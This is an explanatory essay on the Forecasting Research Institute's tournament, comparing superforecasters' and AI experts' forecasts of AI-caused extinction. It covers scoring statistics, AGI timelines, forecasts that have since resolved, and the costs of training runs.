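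The two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calculated that one of the best cruxes would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. Several cruxes pointing the same way might close more of it, but FRI did not ask about combinations, and people may be bad at predicting what will change their minds.

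This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a long list of questions and a clumsy website stopped the tournament's two sides from agreeing. FRI had removed most of the obstacles participants complained about, but the two sides still disagreed. FRI also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one EA Forum user noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The study has other weaknesses. FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly, and they may have been harder to persuade than typical participants. The worried group also put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

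The failure to agree does not show which side was right. One forum user suggested that the worried side needs longer arguments because it is predicting something that has never happened, while sceptics can point to the past. Another user agreed, but thought the result still counted heavily against the worried side, because a long argument about the future that fails to move good forecasters is probably wrong. FRI traced part of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

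The study gives more support to the objection about the extinction threshold. FRI also asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Spreading the sceptics' 30% evenly over the thousand years would give about 2.3% by 2100, roughly 19 times their final estimate for existential catastrophe. But the sceptics may expect most of the danger to come after 2100, and FRI changed both the list of harms and the period, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the higher figure.

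A question about loss of control would probably still have divided the two groups. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. But when FRI asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects humans to stay in charge for another four centuries is unlikely to see much risk of losing control by 2100, even if the question includes outcomes in which people survive.

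## Whether a short-range track record carries over to AI extinction

Superforecasters earned their title on questions such as who would win an election or whether two countries would go to war within a year. In the tournament, they estimated the risk of AI extinction, which might be 78 years away, which most of them gave less than one chance in a hundred, and which would come from a technology nobody had built yet. Critics have argued that each of these differences makes the superforecasters' record a poor guide to the accuracy of their 0.38% estimate.

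At a workshop on long-term forecasting in Oxford in June 2022, as the tournament was starting, one forecaster recalled that Tetlock had once answered his sceptics by pointing to a "Goldilocks zone" of questions less than a few years out, where people have good data and forecasting works noticeably better. Extinction by 2100 is far outside that zone, and the forecaster worried that small errors would compound over the decades. The forecaster gave the example of the 2016 US presidential election, when one well-known model gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance and another gave her 98%. The models differed largely because they made different assumptions about whether polling errors in different states would go the same way. A forecast for 2100 depends on many more assumptions of that kind.

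### Generalists and specialists

In March 2024 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that people paid too much attention to a question's time horizon. He thought it mattered more how specialised and complex the question was. Nobody would ask a superforecaster instead of a grandmaster for the best chess move, and a charity's grantmakers probably predict the results of their grants better than superforecasters would. Generalists do well on geopolitical questions, which are at the other end of the range. Lifland found it very unclear where long-term questions about AI belong on that range.

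One EA Forum user thought questions about AI were closer to chess than to geopolitics. Everyone grows up hearing about wars and elections, so outsiders have a passable idea of how they work and can look up how often they happen. Until recently few outsiders knew much about AI, and there is no list of past cases to count. Another user replied that extinction from AI is partly a geopolitical question, because it would involve humanity losing some kind of struggle. This user would trust a leading AI engineer about the next language model, but not about whether an AI could take over the planet in a month with tiny machines. Some of the tournament's teams treated the question as military. One team listed American forces around the world, under the sea and in space, along with those of Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, as obstacles to a hostile AI.

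A critic on LessWrong thought that forecasting AI risk was mostly a matter of choosing the right comparison, and that AI was more like a new species than a new technology. Someone replied that a good forecast also requires knowledge of regulation and of how fast societies adopt inventions, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. That reply is a good reason not to treat AI researchers as specialists in the whole question. It is a weaker reason to trust superforecasters, whose record comes from conflicts between states of roughly known strength. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would be a stronger opponent than any state, and past wars can't show which side is right.

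In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger declined to choose between the groups. He could see a case for trusting superforecasters if the world carries on much as before, and for trusting experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. He also warned against settling on a figure between the two groups' forecasts, because the true risk might be lower or higher than both. He suggested that people test a decision using 0.3% and then 3%, and be less confident in it if the result changes. The economist Matt Clancy studied whether scientific research does more good than harm, and got very different results depending on which group's forecasts he used.

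### Probabilities too small to check

Even a long record on the right kind of question would be little evidence of how well someone judges rare events. Suppose that many possible disasters each have a 3% chance of happening, and that one forecaster assigns each of them 3% while another assigns each 0.38%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0291 and 0.0298. The gap is the square of the difference between their forecasts, (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007 per question.

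On any single question, luck matters far more than this average gap. The gap's standard deviation is 2 × (0.03 − 0.0038) × √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.009, which is 13 times its average. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the effect of luck by √*n*. The better forecaster's average lead would therefore reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, after about (2 × 13)², or roughly 680, questions. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still need about 390.

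The skill that superforecasters have demonstrated is much easier to detect. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters, a gap dozens of times larger than 0.0007. Someone could therefore qualify as a superforecaster while giving every rare event an eighth of its true probability, or eight times its true probability.

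How FRI asked the question may also matter. It surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, many of them very low, and asked them to answer again in odds instead of percentages. Their medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. When FRI later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger couldn't tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that extinction was very unlikely.

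FRI had not tried the new format on superforecasters or experts by the time of the 2024 interview. One of its employees, giving a personal opinion, expected a smaller effect on them, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. An EA Forum user thought the effect could still be large, and imagined the new format dividing the superforecasters' estimates by a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand. With those hypothetical reductions, superforecasters would put extinction from AI at about 4 in a million and experts at 3 in a million, and the disagreement would disappear. There is no evidence for such a large effect, but if the tournament's format did distort its figures in this way, it made them too high, which does not support critics who think 0.38% is too low.

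The same user suspected that earlier estimates had influenced the experts. The background material on AI risk listed seven estimates, of which four were exactly 5% and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The user thought that experts had been afraid to stray far from 5%, and that superforecasters had resisted this influence because they noticed that most of the numbers came from effective altruists. The participant who put extinction from AI at 22% had the opposite theory, that people took Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the most alarmed position anyone respectable held, and worried participants didn't want to go above it.

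Fear of going above 10% can't explain either median. A person who privately believed 20% and wrote down 10% would still have been above both medians. A pull towards the 5% on the list fits the experts' first private median of 6% better, but they then moved away from it, down to 3%. Another participant thought the experts resembled the people who had answered earlier surveys. If the list affected the superforecasters at all, it probably raised their estimates. Without a group that never saw the list, nobody can measure the effect.

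### How soon AGI arrives and how dangerous it is

A low estimate of extinction from AI can come from thinking that AGI is far off, or from thinking that it would be fairly safe. FRI tried to separate the two in the survey after the tournament that Alexander quoted. The 78 superforecasters who answered had a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, slightly lower than the full group's. FRI then asked them and 23 AI experts to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070:

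| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

An EA Forum reader thought the superforecasters' answers implied a strangely low chance of AGI by 2070. The chance of extinction from AI has to be at least the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does. If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.225% and the chance of extinction given AGI is 1%, the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be more than 22.5%.

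The tournament's direct forecasts seem to contradict this. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, reported that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2070. But when the later survey asked directly about AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was only 13%, so the reader's inference was roughly right for that group and that definition of AGI.

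Much of the difference between the survey and the tournament comes from how they defined AGI. The survey required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world, whereas the tournament only required Bostrom to say that AGI had arrived. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, compared with 78 in the survey. Some answers also changed with the wording. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is only two years later.

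The reader's calculation would have been risky even with a single definition, because medians don't multiply the way one person's probabilities do. For example, three forecasters might think that only AGI could make AI kill everyone. If they put the chance of AGI at 20%, 50% and 80%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 5%, their overall estimates of extinction are 0.2%, 0.05% and 4%. The median overall estimate is 0.2% and the median estimate given AGI is 1%. Dividing the first by the second implies a 20% chance of AGI, but the group's actual median is 50%.

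Each row of the table is still informative on its own. With no assumption about AGI, the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, it was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do. The ratio fell to just over two when the forecasts extended to 2200, so superforecasters seem to have expected much of the danger to come long after AGI arrived. The survey question, as FRI quoted it, asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause, so some of the 1% may reflect the risk of nuclear war or disease.

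### The forecasts that have come due

In September 2025 FRI reported on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. They included four on AI: the best scores on three tests of language models, and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred:

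| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, since better language models improved all of them at once, so they should count as closer to one surprise than to four. A single surprise favours the experts by only two or three to one. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities for all four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes independence.

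The superforecasters had some warning that AI could progress faster than forecasters expected. In July 2022, during the tournament, a Google model raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%, while forecasters in an earlier experiment had expected 12.7%. One participant cited that experiment as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers in the experiment, which was run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, had improved by its second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The review recommends finding out which kinds of forecaster predict AI best before deciding how to weight their long-range forecasts.

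Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse. Experts were too optimistic about some technologies. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts on AI and climate expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

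Two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. They had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians were no more accurate than forecasts that continued the trend.

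Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, which is the most important result for the argument about extinction. Karger had partly expected this. In 2024 he predicted that the results would be "muddled", with experts perhaps ahead on AI, and pointed out that worried and unworried participants had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. Exponential growth can look flat at first, so two people can make the same forecasts for 2024 and completely different ones for the rest of the century. The lack of correlation therefore isn't evidence that the low estimates are wrong, but it does remove the argument that people should accept them because better forecasters made them.

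### What training an AI costs

Participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run. For 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts of all kinds. Hadshar noted in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that GPT-4 may have cost $50 million to train in August 2022, by the research group Epoch's estimate. If so, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it in October 2022. Epoch put the largest run of 2023 at $61 million and expected costs to grow 34% to 91% a year, which would mean $82 million to $117 million in 2024, above both groups' forecasts. Epoch's figures are estimates because AI companies seldom publish what they spend.

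The forecasts for 2030 changed more during the debates. The AI experts' median fell from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' median. Participants who argued for low numbers said that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, that companies were cutting budgets and that developers would run short of data. Epoch's growth rates would give between about $470 million and $5.7 billion in 2030, so the experts started above that range and ended well below it. Only five to seven AI experts answered such questions, so one or two changing their minds could account for much of the fall. Even so, discussion probably made this forecast worse, which gives critics some reason to question whether the experts' fall from 6% to 3% on extinction was an improvement.

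Early results like these favour people who expect fast progress. A single $36 million training run disproves a forecast that none will cost more than $35 million, but nobody can disprove a forecast of $10 billion by 2030 until that year. The test scores are a fairer comparison because those questions were about 2024, so forecasts that were too high would also have been proved wrong by then.

### What fast progress changes

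AI has since moved from contest mathematics to open research problems, and it has begun to compete with forecasters. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander thought the best human forecasters and the best AI systems were too close to tell apart clearly.

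Alexander's post also returned to a problem he had faced after the tournament three years earlier, which was how far to defer to superforecasters. He thought it foolish to doubt them on elections and wars, but wrote that there was less evidence about "long-term, society-wide, and truly weird events", and that AI experts, including many rationalists, had predicted the course of AI better. He then asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which his movement was working towards. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview.

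The record does support shorter timelines than the superforecasters gave in 2022, but their own answers limit how much it would change their estimate of extinction. If recent progress had convinced them that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070, and they still gave extinction a 1% chance in that case, their overall estimate would rise from 0.225% to about 1%, a third of the experts' headline 3%. An early arrival would raise it further because more of the century would remain for something to go wrong, and they gave 3% when the period ran to 2200. To reach Alexander's 33%, they would have to change their minds about what AGI does once it exists, and test scores provide very little evidence about that.

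The superforecasters' short-range misses on AI are some evidence about their extinction forecasts, because the same assumption may lie behind both. The sceptics in FRI's follow-up study assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption led to poor forecasts of AI's abilities, so it deserves less trust when applied to AI's effects. But an AI that can pass an exam may still be far from able to transform an economy, let alone kill everyone in it. The superforecasters' main forecast about effects, a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, is still untested.

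The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. A yes would mean the superforecasters' timelines were seriously wrong, but their forecast of what happens after AGI would still have to be tested over the following 70 years.
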